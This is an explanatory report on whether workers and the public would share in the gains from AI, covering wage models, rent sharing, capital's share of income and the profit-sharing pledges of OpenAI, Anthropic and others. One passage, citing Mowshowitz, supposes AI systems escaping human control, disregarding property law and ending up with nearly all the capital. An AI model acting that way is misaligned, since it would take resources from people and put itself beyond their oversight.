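Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson put more emphasis on workers' bargaining power in their 2023 book *Power and Progress*. They argue that early textile machinery mainly replaced skilled workers, who had few ways to resist. Most could not vote, and magistrates could jail them for breaking a contract with their employer. Later technologies such as railways created new kinds of work, while unions and wider voting rights helped workers claim more of what they produced.

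The dates support only part of Acemoglu and Johnson's account. Real wages were already growing by 0.86% a year between 1830 and 1860, before the Reform Act of 1867 and before laws in the 1870s gave unions firm legal protection, so political power probably did not start the recovery. The jobs that railways created fit the earlier date better. Political power could still help explain why wages grew faster than output after 1860. Their account is also compatible with Allen's, since workers can bargain for more when employers have enough capital to want more of them.

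If wages recovered mainly because of investment, they might recover again with AI without much help, provided that new capital still required workers. If the recovery depended on unions and votes, workers could wait a long time for a share of the gains from AI unless they organised to get one.

The blog Conversable Economist (2019) described a similar combination of fast technical progress, stagnant typical wages and rapidly rising profits in the United States in recent decades. The parallel is loose because the size of the US gap between pay and output also depends on which prices economists use.

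### Who shared in a firm's success

Some workers gain directly when their employer controls a valuable technology, because the firm pays out part of its above-normal profit as higher wages. Economists call this rent sharing. It is hard to measure because a profitable firm may pay well only because it hires better workers.

Kline, Petkova and colleagues (2019), in *Who Profits from Patents?*, avoided this problem by using US patent office decisions. They compared firms whose first patent application was initially allowed with firms whose first application was initially rejected, within the same technical field and year. The two groups had similar pay and profits before the decision, and the firms' characteristics did little to predict which would succeed. The researchers then used tax records to follow each firm and its employees.

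Most patents are worth little, so the researchers focused on the fifth of applications with the highest predicted value. Winning initial approval for one of these raised the firm's surplus (wages plus profit before interest, taxes and depreciation) by about $12,400 per worker a year, and average pay by about $3,700. Workers therefore received about 29 cents of each extra dollar, with a plausible range of 10 to 57 cents. Approval of the less valuable patents had no detectable effect on surplus or pay, as one would expect if the patents themselves caused the gains.

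The average conceals large differences between employees.

| Employees | Rise in yearly pay after approval |
|---|---|
| Inventors | $16,900 |
| Everyone except inventors | $2,200 |
| Highest-paid quarter | $8,100 |
| Other three quarters | None detected |
| Men | $5,900 |
| Women | None detected |
| Those who had stayed since the application | $7,800 |
| New hires | None detected |

Higher pay for company officers, mostly senior managers, could account for the whole rise in average pay. Employees who had stayed since the patent application earned about 61 cents more for each extra dollar of surplus per worker. The successful firms also employed about 22% more people, so outsiders gained jobs, but their pay was no higher than it would have been without the patent.

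Kline and colleagues explain the pattern by how hard each worker is to replace. They estimate that replacing an experienced employee at one of these firms costs about as much as a new hire earns in a year. The firm pays more to keep such people, and they did become less likely to leave. Those who left anyway did not earn more elsewhere, which suggests that the raises reflected their value to that firm and not a new reputation for talent.

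Half of these firms had 17 employees or fewer when they applied, so the 29-cent figure may not hold for a giant AI company. However, the effects were similar in the larger and smaller halves of the sample. The high pay of leading AI researchers fits the finding that firms share more with workers who are hard to replace.

### Cheap cloth and lost wages

By a rough calculation, rent sharing gives a firm's employees about 90 cents of every $100 of surplus from its new technology. This assumes that the owners keep $2.20 and that employees receive 29 cents of each dollar the firm retains. The remaining $97 or so goes to people outside the firm. The calculation combines estimates from different periods and kinds of firm, but it suggests that working for a successful innovator could never be the main way most people benefit.

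Most people have benefited from past technologies as buyers, and buyers can gain a lot while particular workers lose. Imagine a weaving machine that saves each of 1,000 households £2 a year on cloth and earns its inventor £50 a year, while 20 weavers each lose £30 a year in wages. The country gains £2,050 a year and loses £600, so it is £1,450 better off. The inventor's £50 is only about 3% of that net gain, much as Nordhaus would predict. But a weaver who saves £2 on cloth is still £28 a year poorer, and that loss could last for the rest of the weaver's working life.

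Taking the inventor's whole profit would give each weaver only £2.50. A tax of 60 pence on each household would replace all the lost wages and leave every household better off. Jackson and Kanik find something similar in their model of an AI monopoly. When firms first adopt AI, the monopolist's profit is too small to compensate the workers whose wages fall. Taxing profit alone is enough only once AI is much more productive. Taxing the workers whose pay rises because AI complements their work can cover the losses at every stage. In the early years, even very generous AI owners might therefore have too little profit to compensate everyone, and governments might also need to tax other people who gained.

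These findings all come from economies that still needed workers. Most buyers in the period Nordhaus studied could benefit from lower prices because they or someone in their family had a job. In Allen's model, wages recovered because additional capital was of little use without workers to use it. That limit would not apply to the fully automated machines Trammell describes.

Rent sharing depends even more directly on workers, because employees get a share of the profit only while they are expensive to replace. The DeepSeek engineer who expects AI to match their code within a year can probably still bargain for higher pay, but would lose most of that power if it did.

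## Whether cheaper goods would make up for lost wages

Suppose a household earns $60,000 a year and spends all of it. AI makes $20,000 worth of its purchases 90% cheaper, while housing and everything else still cost $40,000. The same purchases now cost $42,000 in total, so the household can still afford them all unless its pay falls by more than 30%, and it has money left over if its pay falls by less than that.

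The largest percentage pay cut that lower prices can cover equals the share of a worker's spending that goes to the cheaper goods, multiplied by the percentage fall in their prices.

| Share of spending on goods AI makes cheaper | Prices fall 50% | Prices fall 90% | Prices fall 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 5% | 9% | 9.9% |
| One third | 17% | 30% | 33% |
| Two thirds | 33% | 60% | 66% |
| Nine tenths | 45% | 81% | 89% |

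Once prices have fallen by 90%, further falls hardly help the household. It gains much more if AI makes other things cheap too, most importantly housing. Robots might build houses cheaply, and land costs little in most places. Trammell calculates that the price of a typical American house, about $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. People pay a lot for land in cities because it is close to jobs and other people, and AI can't make more of such land.

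The 30% limit assumes that the household wants the same things as before, but it could buy more of what has become cheap and less of the rest. If it always chose to spend a third of its income on the cheaper goods, it could take a 54% pay cut, to about $27,900, and be as well off as before. It would have more than four times as much of the cheaper goods but less than half as much housing and other expensive things. Few families could easily accept half as much housing in exchange for more software, so the true limit is probably closer to 30% than to 54%.

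The fall in prices also depends on how much cheaper AI is than the worker it replaces. If AI does a $60,000 job for $57,000, customers save at most 5% and the worker loses the whole wage. If it does the job for $600, customers can save up to 99%. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell said the first case was possible but unlikely to be common, because AI that could do so many jobs would probably be far cheaper than people.

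The cost of a given level of AI falls 13-fold each year, which supports Trammell's view. At that rate, AI that cost $57,000 this year would cost about $4,400 next year. But a sole seller could keep the price just below the worker's wage for much longer.

### How capital and labour divide income

Economists often describe an economy's output with this formula:

Y = A × [a × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

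Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, A is the level of technology, and a sets how much capital matters. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily firms swap workers for machines, and Allen put it at about 0.2 for industrial Britain. The formula is called a constant elasticity of substitution production function because σ stays the same however much capital there is.

If workers and owners each receive what an extra unit of their labour or capital adds to output, then

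capital income / labour income = a/(1−a) × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

When σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so capital's share of income falls as capital grows. This happens because extra machines are of little use without extra workers. When σ is 1, the shares stay the same. More capital raises capital's share only when σ is above 1, in which case economists call capital and labour gross substitutes.

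Suppose capital receives 40% of income at first, and the amount of capital then quadruples while the number of workers stays the same.

| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of income | Falls to 14% | Rises to 57% |
| Output | Rises 43% | Rises 96% |
| Wages | Rise 104% | Rise 40% |
| Owners' total income | Falls 49% | Rises 180% |

Wages rise in both cases. When σ is 2, workers receive a smaller share of a much larger output, so pay can rise even as the labour share falls. Adding capital never lowers wages in this formula, but wages can fall when technology changes what machines can do, because that changes the formula.

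### Why capital might receive nearly all income

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate unless governments redistribute it or a shock such as a war destroys it. In December 2025, Trammell and Patel argued that Piketty was wrong about the past but would probably be right about a world with advanced AI.

Piketty's theory holds only if capital and labour are already gross substitutes. Trammell and Patel reply that capital's share of income in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%, even though capital has grown enormously. They also cite a 2019 review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that labour was scarcer than capital.

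Trammell and Patel expect this to change under full automation, when machines are plentiful and can make every good and service, or a close substitute, without human labour. No industry has reached that point. Trammell told Patel that about half the value of American computers and electronics still goes to labour, if you count the people who make the parts and the factory machines. With full automation, capital's share could rise towards 100%.

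Income would then be about as unequal as the ownership of capital. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Company shares, which would probably gain the most from automation, are more unequally owned than wealth as a whole. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of publicly traded shares held by households, and the poorest half own 1%, partly because about 42% of Americans own none.

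Trammell and Patel also expect the gap to keep growing, because rich people save more and large investors earn higher returns. Private companies, which small investors mostly can't buy into, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and now hold 19%. Suppose one family has $100 million earning 7% a year and another has $1 million earning 5%, and both reinvest everything. After 50 years the first family is about 257 times as rich as the second, up from 100 times. Today the second family could partly catch up by working, but wages would add little if nearly all income came from capital.

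If machines could run without workers, poor countries would lose their main way of catching up with rich ones, which is to import machines that make their cheap labour more productive. A large workforce would no longer give a country an advantage.

The essay is about shares of income and leaves open whether the household in the example could still afford what it used to buy. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell wrote that people might still work under full automation and that their wages "may even be very high". A household could therefore get richer every year while falling further behind the owners of capital.

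### Objections to Trammell and Patel

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income but doubts it would reach 100%. People save only if the return makes up for both waiting, which Albrecht puts at 3% to 5% a year, and the value their equipment loses. Fast progress makes equipment obsolete, so AI hardware might lose 30% of its value each year. A $100,000 robot would then have to add about $33,000 a year to output, however many robots there already were. If the return fell below that, people would stop adding capital, perhaps when its share had reached 70% or 80%.

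Under full automation, though, a shortage of workers could not lower the return on capital. The return might still fall if land or energy ran short, or if people had all the machine-made goods they wanted. Trammell and Patel think natural resources would take a long time to become a serious limit, because they currently account for only about 5% of world income. Even if capital's share rose only to 80%, reducing labour's share from 60% to 20%, output would have to triple just to keep the average wage where it was.

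Albrecht goes too far in writing that labour would become worthless if machines were perfect substitutes for it. If a machine that can do a person's job rents for $20 an hour, an employer would still pay the person up to $20. The danger is that the machine's rent might fall to 20 cents, and the most an employer would pay the person would fall with it.

In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's assumptions, but thinks their unstated assumptions are unlikely to hold. People would have to keep control of AI systems far more capable than themselves, and those systems would have to respect human property law. If AIs could own property, they would invest better than people and end up with nearly all the capital. This objection makes the outlook worse for workers, because today's owners could lose their wealth too.

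Mowshowitz would not mind if other people owned galaxies, so long as everyone had plenty and the rich could not turn their wealth into political power. But people who had no capital and could not sell their labour would starve unless someone gave them money, however cheap food became. Albrecht warns that taxing capital to fund these payments would discourage saving, which would lower wages as long as workers still needed machines. Mowshowitz replies that a very small tax would be enough in such a rich economy.

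The two critics are partly discussing different periods. Mowshowitz asks why anyone would measure how easily machines can replace workers once they have already replaced them. Albrecht is more concerned with the years before then, when people still have jobs and ordinary economics applies. That period matters most to people working today, although it could be short.

By June 2026 Trammell was less certain, and in the interview with Patel called the effect of full automation on capital's share "ambiguous", because people might spend most of their money on services that only humans could provide. Trammell was also less worried about private companies, since they made up less than 20% of the value of all but the smallest American firms, and OpenAI and Anthropic would probably sell shares to the public soon. Public listings would help small investors, but not people who own no shares.

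### Wages that rise and then collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. As technology improves, machines can do harder tasks. The economy needs every kind of task, so a shortage of one limits what the others can produce.

One of their examples has ten units of capital per unit of labour and tasks that are very poor substitutes for one another. The table gives the results of their formulas, with output and wages set to 1 before any automation.

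| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | Nearly 100% |
| 83% | 8.6 | 6.7 | 78% |
| 88% | 10.7 | 3.4 | 32% |
| 91% | 11 | 1 | 9% |

At first, workers move into the tasks that machines can't do, and wages rise because those tasks were holding back output. Eventually there are too many workers for those tasks, so some have to do work that machines can also do, and their wage falls to the cost of using a machine instead. The numbers illustrate how quickly a long rise in wages could reverse, but they are not a forecast.

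More capital can delay the collapse. Labour stays scarce as long as

K/L > Φ/(1−Φ)

where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. With ten units of capital per unit of labour, wages stay above a machine's earnings until machines can do 91% of tasks. With 99 units, they do so until machines can do 99%. Wages can therefore keep rising if investment stays ahead of automation. Once machines can do everything, no amount of extra capital will help.

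In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages rise indefinitely if machines take over a steady fraction of the remaining tasks each year and some tasks always remain. Wages collapse if machines can do every task within 20 years, or within five. If AI automates many tasks quickly but leaves a long list of harder ones, wages collapse and then recover as capital catches up with automation, a little like the end of Engels' pause. Wages do worse if minerals or other fixed resources run short, and better if AI also speeds up research.

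### Wages that stay above a floor

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AGI can do any job, given enough computing. If the computing needed for an accountant's work costs $10 an hour, nobody will pay an accountant more than that. But chips have other uses, so neither the cost of computing nor the accountant's wage falls to zero.

As the world builds more computers, labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and that all the world's computers can manage about 10^21. The world's billions of brains therefore still have far more capacity than its computers. In the long run, computers might reach 10^54 operations a second, and people's contribution would be almost too small to measure.

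Even so, Restrepo argues that total wages would be higher than before AGI. If some workers moved to a zone without AI and produced what they used to, they would earn at least their old wages. In an efficient market, moving them could not raise total output, so they must already be producing, and earning, at least as much outside the zone.

On this view, cheaper goods would make up for lower pay. If AI does an accountant's work for very little, it also grows food and builds houses for very little, so a small wage buys a lot. In the household example, all $60,000 would go to things that AI makes cheaper.

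The argument fails if workers need something that AI can't produce, such as land. Suppose a farmer in the zone sells $70,000 of food a year and pays $10,000 in rent, which leaves $60,000. If demand for land from data centres and solar farms raises the rent to $35,000, the farmer keeps only $35,000. Restrepo acknowledges this problem and replies that wages and land rents combined would still rise, but that helps the farmer only if the farmer owns the land.

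The result also applies to workers as a group, so an individual accountant or driver could still be worse off. Restrepo compares future wages with those in an economy where computers do no work. Present wages already include whatever workers have gained from computers, so they could fall a long way and still be no lower than wages in that economy. In Korinek and Suh's table, the wage after the collapse also equals the wage before any automation, so the two models differ less than the words "collapse" and "higher" suggest.

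In Restrepo's model, how suddenly pay falls depends on whether chips or software are scarce. If the software exists but there are too few chips, AI takes over each job gradually, and workers have time to move to other work. If chips are plentiful but the software is missing, a single breakthrough can suddenly cut an occupation's pay.

### Wages that stagnate while some people gain

Wages can also stop growing long before machines can do everything. In many textbook models, owners respond to higher returns by saving more, until the return falls back to its original level and workers have received the gains from automation. In the model in *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022), families sometimes lose or spend their fortunes, so capital never becomes plentiful enough to bring the return all the way back down. As a result, automation permanently raises the return on wealth, and wages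 can stagnate or fall.

Moll and colleagues compared the model with the US economy since 1980, which grew by roughly 2% a year. Incomes in the bottom half stagnated, but those of the top 1% tripled. They estimate that the return on investors' wealth rose by 0.5 to 2 percentage points. When they added the automation of routine jobs to the model, real wages fell at the bottom and in the middle, and inequality among top incomes rose by about three-quarters as much as it did in reality.

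Jackson and Kanik take into account that people have to build AI, which the other models leave out. They divide workers into those AI can replace, such as customer service staff, those who help to build it, such as engineers, and those in neither group, such as nurses. With equal numbers of each and the values in one of their main illustrations, a 50% improvement in AI after firms begin to adopt it would change pay as follows.

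| | Change |
|---|---|
| Workers who build AI | +46% |
| Workers who neither build it nor compete with it | +5% |
| Workers whom AI can replace | −35% |
| Total output | +5% |

The economy grows, but a third of its workers lose more than the household in the example could absorb. In this model, if some customer service staff retrain as engineers, they earn more, but the gap between the two wages stays the same. Having more engineers makes AI cheaper to build, which lowers the pay of the workers who compete with it.

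Jackson and Kanik assume that AI always needs some people to build it. If AGI could design and build its successors, the engineers would lose their advantage too. It may also be hard to tell in advance which group a worker belongs to. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, expect AI to change the value of human expertise as well as the number of jobs. They think it is very difficult to predict which occupations will do well.

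### Whether people will still pay for people

Even if machines could do every job, they might not replace everyone, because customers sometimes want a person. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas predicts that spending will move to a "relational sector", where the human is part of what the customer is buying. When farms and factories became more productive, people used the money they saved to buy services, and most of those who lost their jobs eventually found new ones.

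Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, told Patel that AI might do a doctor's paperwork and make the diagnosis, but patients might pay extra to hear the result from a person. A doctor's presence may be part of the service, whereas horses only provided transport, so people stopped using them once they had something better.

Imas described an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. They valued a unique print made by a person much more than one made by AI. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print fell a lot, while that of the AI print stayed the same. Buyers apparently wanted a connection with one artist. This supports Imas's idea, but few jobs resemble making a unique work of art.

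If machines made everything except human services, the average wage would depend largely on how much people with money chose to spend on those services. Suppose people spend 20% of all income on them, so that labour's share of income is 20%. If that share used to be 60% and the economy has grown fivefold, the average wage is two-thirds higher than before. With the same growth but only 2% of income spent on human services, the average wage is 83% lower.

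In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell accepts that the usual argument for a collapsing labour share overlooks such services, but in the interview with Patel still thought the collapse more likely, because machines also create new things to buy. A Mongolian economist centuries ago might have expected people to tire of horses, yoghurt and tents and spend all their extra wealth on singers, but people found many other uses for it, and singers still receive a negligible share.

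Another difficulty, Patel argued, is that the richest people invest most of their wealth. If they prefer more data centres to more human services, and robots build the data centres, very little of that money reaches workers. Those who save the most also come to own the most, so their preferences count for more over time. Imas replied that the return on data centres would fall once the world had enough of them, and owners would then spend more.

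Computing provides evidence for both sides. The number of transistors has grown enormously, yet spending on computing has fallen as a share of the economy, so people could use many more machines without spending most of their income on them. But Patel noted in June that Nvidia's H100 AI chip cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though much better chips were available. People had found new uses for computing faster than companies could supply it.

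Restrepo doubts that a preference for human workers could support high wages indefinitely. Few parents would refuse a much better AI doctor for a sick child because it lacked a human touch. Society could also reserve some jobs for people by law. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. Households would then pay more than necessary for these services, so they would bear some of the cost of the higher wages themselves.

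### What the wage data show so far

*Labor share of economic growth hits new low* (Scheid, 2026) reported on June 30 that American workers were receiving their smallest share in decades, while productivity was rising. We would expect this if AI had begun to move income from workers to owners, but labour's share of American corporate income has fallen sharply since 2000, and the fall began long before companies could buy AI that did office work.

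Part of that fall in labour's share may not be real. Work by the economists Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, which appears in econjared's *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, attributes about a third of it to business owners who report their pay as profit because of the tax rules. Many of them are doctors, consultants and financiers who own the firms they work in. Another study, which Imas described to Patel, found no long-term fall when it used the same accounting rules throughout. Any error in the measured fall would also affect Moll and colleagues' results, because they chose the amount of automation in their model to match it.

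Employment data showed little effect from AI by mid-2026. Imas said one had to "squint" to see any effect in the latest report from Yale University's Budget Lab, even for software engineers. Hiring of junior programmers was growing a little more slowly, while demand for senior ones had, if anything, increased. But workers can lose income without becoming unemployed. Automatic exchanges gradually replaced American telephone operators between 1920 and 1940, and many of them ended up in jobs that paid less.

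Good wage figures would not rule out a later collapse in wages. In Korinek and Suh's example, workers still receive more than three-quarters of all income when wages peak. A small decline in labour's share of income would not show that a collapse had started either, since wages can rise while the share falls.

Jobs in which AI already does nearly every task would provide better evidence. If customers pay extra to keep a person involved, Imas is probably right about those jobs. If they switch to the cheaper machine, Trammell is probably right. Imas complained that economists have almost no data on what customers would pay, and that the main American database of the tasks in each job is poor and rarely updated.

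## What AI companies and governments have promised to share

If AI left few jobs that paid enough to live on, most people would need some of the income that went to AI's owners. Several AI companies have promised to give part of it away, and politicians in both American parties have discussed taking a share for the public. These promises vary in size, and even more in who could enforce them.

### The Windfall Clause

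In a 2020 report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Cullen O'Keefe and five colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, a contract in which AI companies would commit to giving away part of any enormous profits. In their example, a company would give away nothing from profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that.

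World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so a company that earned $200 billion would owe $800 million. A company that earned $2.4 trillion, or 2% of world output, would owe about $251 billion, which is about $30 for each person on Earth.

The idea was to get companies to sign while the expected cost was still low. If a company sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of earning $2.4 trillion in some future year, the clause's expected cost for that year is about $250 million, which the company might accept in return for the goodwill of its staff and of governments. But a company that earned such profits would owe $251 billion, and would have a strong motive and plenty of money to fight the contract. It could also reduce its reported profit by spending its income on research. O'Keefe and his colleagues discussed how to make the contract binding, but left open who would distribute the money.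 No leading AI company has adopted the clause.

### From OpenAI's profit cap to its foundation

OpenAI had made a similar promise in 2019. It had begun as a nonprofit but could not raise enough money from donations, so it set up a company that could take investment. The company's first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI said it expected lower limits for later investors.

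The cap proved easy to change. The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to let it rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in about four years. In October 2025 OpenAI abolished the cap and became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against the interests of shareholders. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. No investor's returns had come close to the cap, so the nonprofit never received any profits above it.

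Whether this was a good trade for the public depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old rules capped investors' combined returns at $1 trillion.

| Total returns from OpenAI | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

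The foundation does better with shares than under the profit cap if OpenAI becomes very successful by ordinary standards, but much worse if OpenAI builds transformative AI and makes enormous profits from it. The foundation also has the right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would make up some of the loss. Even so, the restructuring removed most of the public's claim in the one case OpenAI had designed the cap for.

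The nonprofit might have kept less if outsiders had not intervened. In December 2024 OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control of the company, but it dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The attorneys general had a say because the law treats a charity's property as dedicated to its charitable purpose. The nonprofit can still appoint and remove the company's directors, although nearly the same people sit on both boards. Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, also sued over its change of course, but a federal jury ruled against him in May 2026.

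Legal control may not be enough in a crisis. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave and he was back within five days. In a paper reported by Fortune (2026), Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School counted only three companies that appoint guardians of a mission with power to override investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Fried argues that OpenAI's restructuring does not solve the underlying problem.

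By the end of 2025 the foundation had awarded about $40 million to 208 American nonprofits, and in 2026 it committed $1 billion to further grants. That is less than 1% of what its shares were worth at the restructuring. It has also promised $25 billion, with no deadline, for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. Medical research could benefit almost everyone, but it would not replace lost wages.

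### Anthropic's 5%

On October 18, 2026, a month before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approved. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board can choose to add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. If the board measures each rise from the last one, a tenfold increase in value would allow five additions, for a total of up to 15%.

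Anthropic said its existing public-benefit work, such as safety research and discounts for nonprofits, belongs inside the business because it also has commercial value. The fund could pay for things without commercial value, including large donations or "direct distributions to specific populations". One example Anthropic gave was AI's effect on jobs, a problem it had already committed $200 million to studying and addressing. It thought the pace of AI progress might call for something bolder.

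At Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion, 5% of the shares would be worth about $48 billion. A private foundation with that endowment would have to distribute at least 5% of it, or $2.4 billion, every year. Anthropic chose a limited-liability company (LLC) instead, which has no such minimum, can pay individuals directly and discloses less than a foundation. Anthropic owns all of the LLC, so it controls the shares until the LLC gives them away.

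Outside experts were mostly waiting for details. *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) quotes the accounting professor Brian Mittendorf, who said that the announcement "reflects more of an intention to do things in the future". Phil Buchanan, head of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but wanted to see evidence of what the fund would do. The AI researcher Gary Marcus accused Anthropic of "trying to curry public favor" while keeping control and resisting disclosure. The company named no recipients in October and said it would explain the fund's governance in the following months.

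Anthropic also said that, together with earlier commitments, roughly 20% of its shares would go to the public good. Since the fund starts with 5%, most of that depends on other promises. The best known is the pledge by all seven co-founders to give away 80% of their wealth, which Fortune (2026) reported in June. The founders choose the recipients and the timing, and it would be hard to sue them for being slow. Some smaller gifts have firmer terms. Under the Claude Corps programme, also from June, Anthropic is to pay fellows to work at nonprofits and give at least 400 host organisations $10,000 each, about $4 million in all, plus free use of its models.

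### Who could hold Anthropic to its word

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19 after selling at $83 each. Anthropic (2026) put the total raised at about $119.5 billion, including $26 billion from seven technology companies that bought shares privately. Most of that money has other claims on it. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) counts roughly $900 billion in contractual commitments over many years, nearly all for computing. The people the fund might help have no contract that would let them sue Anthropic for payment, as its suppliers can.

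New shareholders got little power over such decisions. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus filed two days before trading began, describes one special share that carries 50.1% of the general vote but no right to profits. A company formed by the seven founders holds that share. Ordinary shareholders divide the remaining 49.9%, and business partners such as Amazon and Google hold shares with no general vote. By Zinner's reading of the final prospectus, Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%.

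The founders' votes decide only three of the board's seven seats, though. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, fills another three by itself. It also nominates someone for the last seat, but a committee that the founders will probably control has to approve the nominee, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if Anthropic's employees side with them. Trustees choose their own successors, so the public has no say in who serves.

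This arrangement helps protect the pledge from investors. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter was so high that the directors could hardly have refused it, even if they had thought he would be a bad owner. The board of a public benefit corporation has more freedom to turn down such an offer. If Anthropic's directors wanted to make a large gift to displaced workers, they could also defend it as part of the company's purpose.

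It does much less to protect the public from the founders and directors. Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, lets only stockholders with a substantial holding sue directors for neglecting a public benefit, so a bookkeeper who loses a job to Claude could not. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test would come when the public benefit "becomes costly". Anthropic has not faced that test yet, since it made the pledge just before one of the largest share sales in history, when goodwill was especially useful.

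Anthropic plans to publish a yearly account of its progress. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists five goals, one of which is that everyone shares in AI's benefits, and ends with a commentary by the trust. In the report, the company's president, Daniela Amodei, writes that nobody should take its progress "on faith". Yearly reports would make abandoning the fund more embarrassing, but Anthropic chose the goals and assesses its own success.

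### What became of earlier pledges

In 2010 Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started the Giving Pledge, in which very rich people promise to give away at least half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. The pledge is explicitly a moral commitment, not a legal one. It is the closest precedent for the promise by Anthropic's founders, and researchers have had more than fifteen years to observe it.

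The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing American think tank, reviewed the Giving Pledge's record in 2025. Of the 57 American individuals and couples who signed in the first year, 32 were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had nearly quadrupled. By the institute's count, only one living couple from this group, John and Laura Arnold, had given away half of their wealth. Eight of the 22 American signatories who had died had kept the promise.

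The figure for those who have died is more damaging than the figure for the living, who still have time to give. Even a generous donor can get richer while giving. If shares return 10% a year and their owner gives away 5% of the total each year, the fortune nearly doubles in 15 years. To halve it in that time, the owner would have to give away about 13% a year. The better AI does, the faster Anthropic's founders will have to give their money away.

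The institute also estimated that the first signatories had given about $206 billion. Roughly 80% of that went to private foundations, which may hold money for decades before passing it on. The institute opposes great fortunes on principle, and estimates of private wealth and giving are rough. We also can't tell how much these people would have given without the pledge, since those who signed were probably more generous than other billionaires to begin with.

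### Shares of profit that workers bargained for

Workers at SK Hynix, a South Korean maker of memory chips, used their bargaining power to secure a share of its profits. The company's chips are essential to AI computers, and its profits rose sharply with demand. Bonuses were capped, and in 2025 the company's unions threatened to strike. In September the company agreed to remove the cap and put 10% of its operating profit into bonuses every year for ten years. It pays 80% of each year's bonus at once and the rest over the next two years.

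SK Hynix earned an operating profit of about 47 trillion won in 2025. Ten per cent of that, divided among some 34,000 employees, is nearly 140 million won (around $95,000) each. Unions at its larger rival, Samsung Electronics, cited the deal in demanding an end to their own ceiling, and in 2026 they too threatened to strike.

The American car industry has a longer record of sharing profits with workers. General Motors owed about 48,000 factory workers up to $14,500 each for 2024 under its contract with the United Auto Workers. The payment follows a formula based on the company's North American profits, so managers cannot choose to withhold it in a good year.

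These agreements bind the company until they expire unless both sides agree to change them, and workers have received the payments. SK Hynix's bonus pool for one year was worth more than $3 billion, several times what the OpenAI Foundation committed to grants in 2026. But the money goes to people who already have good jobs at a successful company. Workers at its suppliers get none of it, and neither do people elsewhere who lose their jobs to AI. Like other rent sharing, these deals depend on the company needing its workers, because a strike wouldn't threaten a chip factory that could run without them.

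### A public claim on AI companies

Governments could claim a share for people who lack such bargaining power. Pollard and Grantham-Philips reported that OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026. The fund would own a stake in AI-driven growth across many companies and pay the returns directly to people, including those with no investments. The proposal does not bind OpenAI, since only a government could create the fund. Altman has discussed public shareholding with lawmakers of both parties, and OpenAI reportedly offered up to 5% of its equity.

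President Trump has shown interest in such stakes. In August 2025 the US government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants it had already promised into shares. It took no board seat. The deal is a precedent for the government owning part of a technology company, but any gain belongs to the Treasury, and no citizen receives a dividend.

Senator Bernie Sanders went much further in June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that he had proposed a US sovereign wealth fund that would receive half, ten times the share OpenAI was reportedly willing to give up. Such a law would bind the companies, although they would certainly challenge it in court and a later Congress could repeal it. No one had received money from any of these plans by December 2026.

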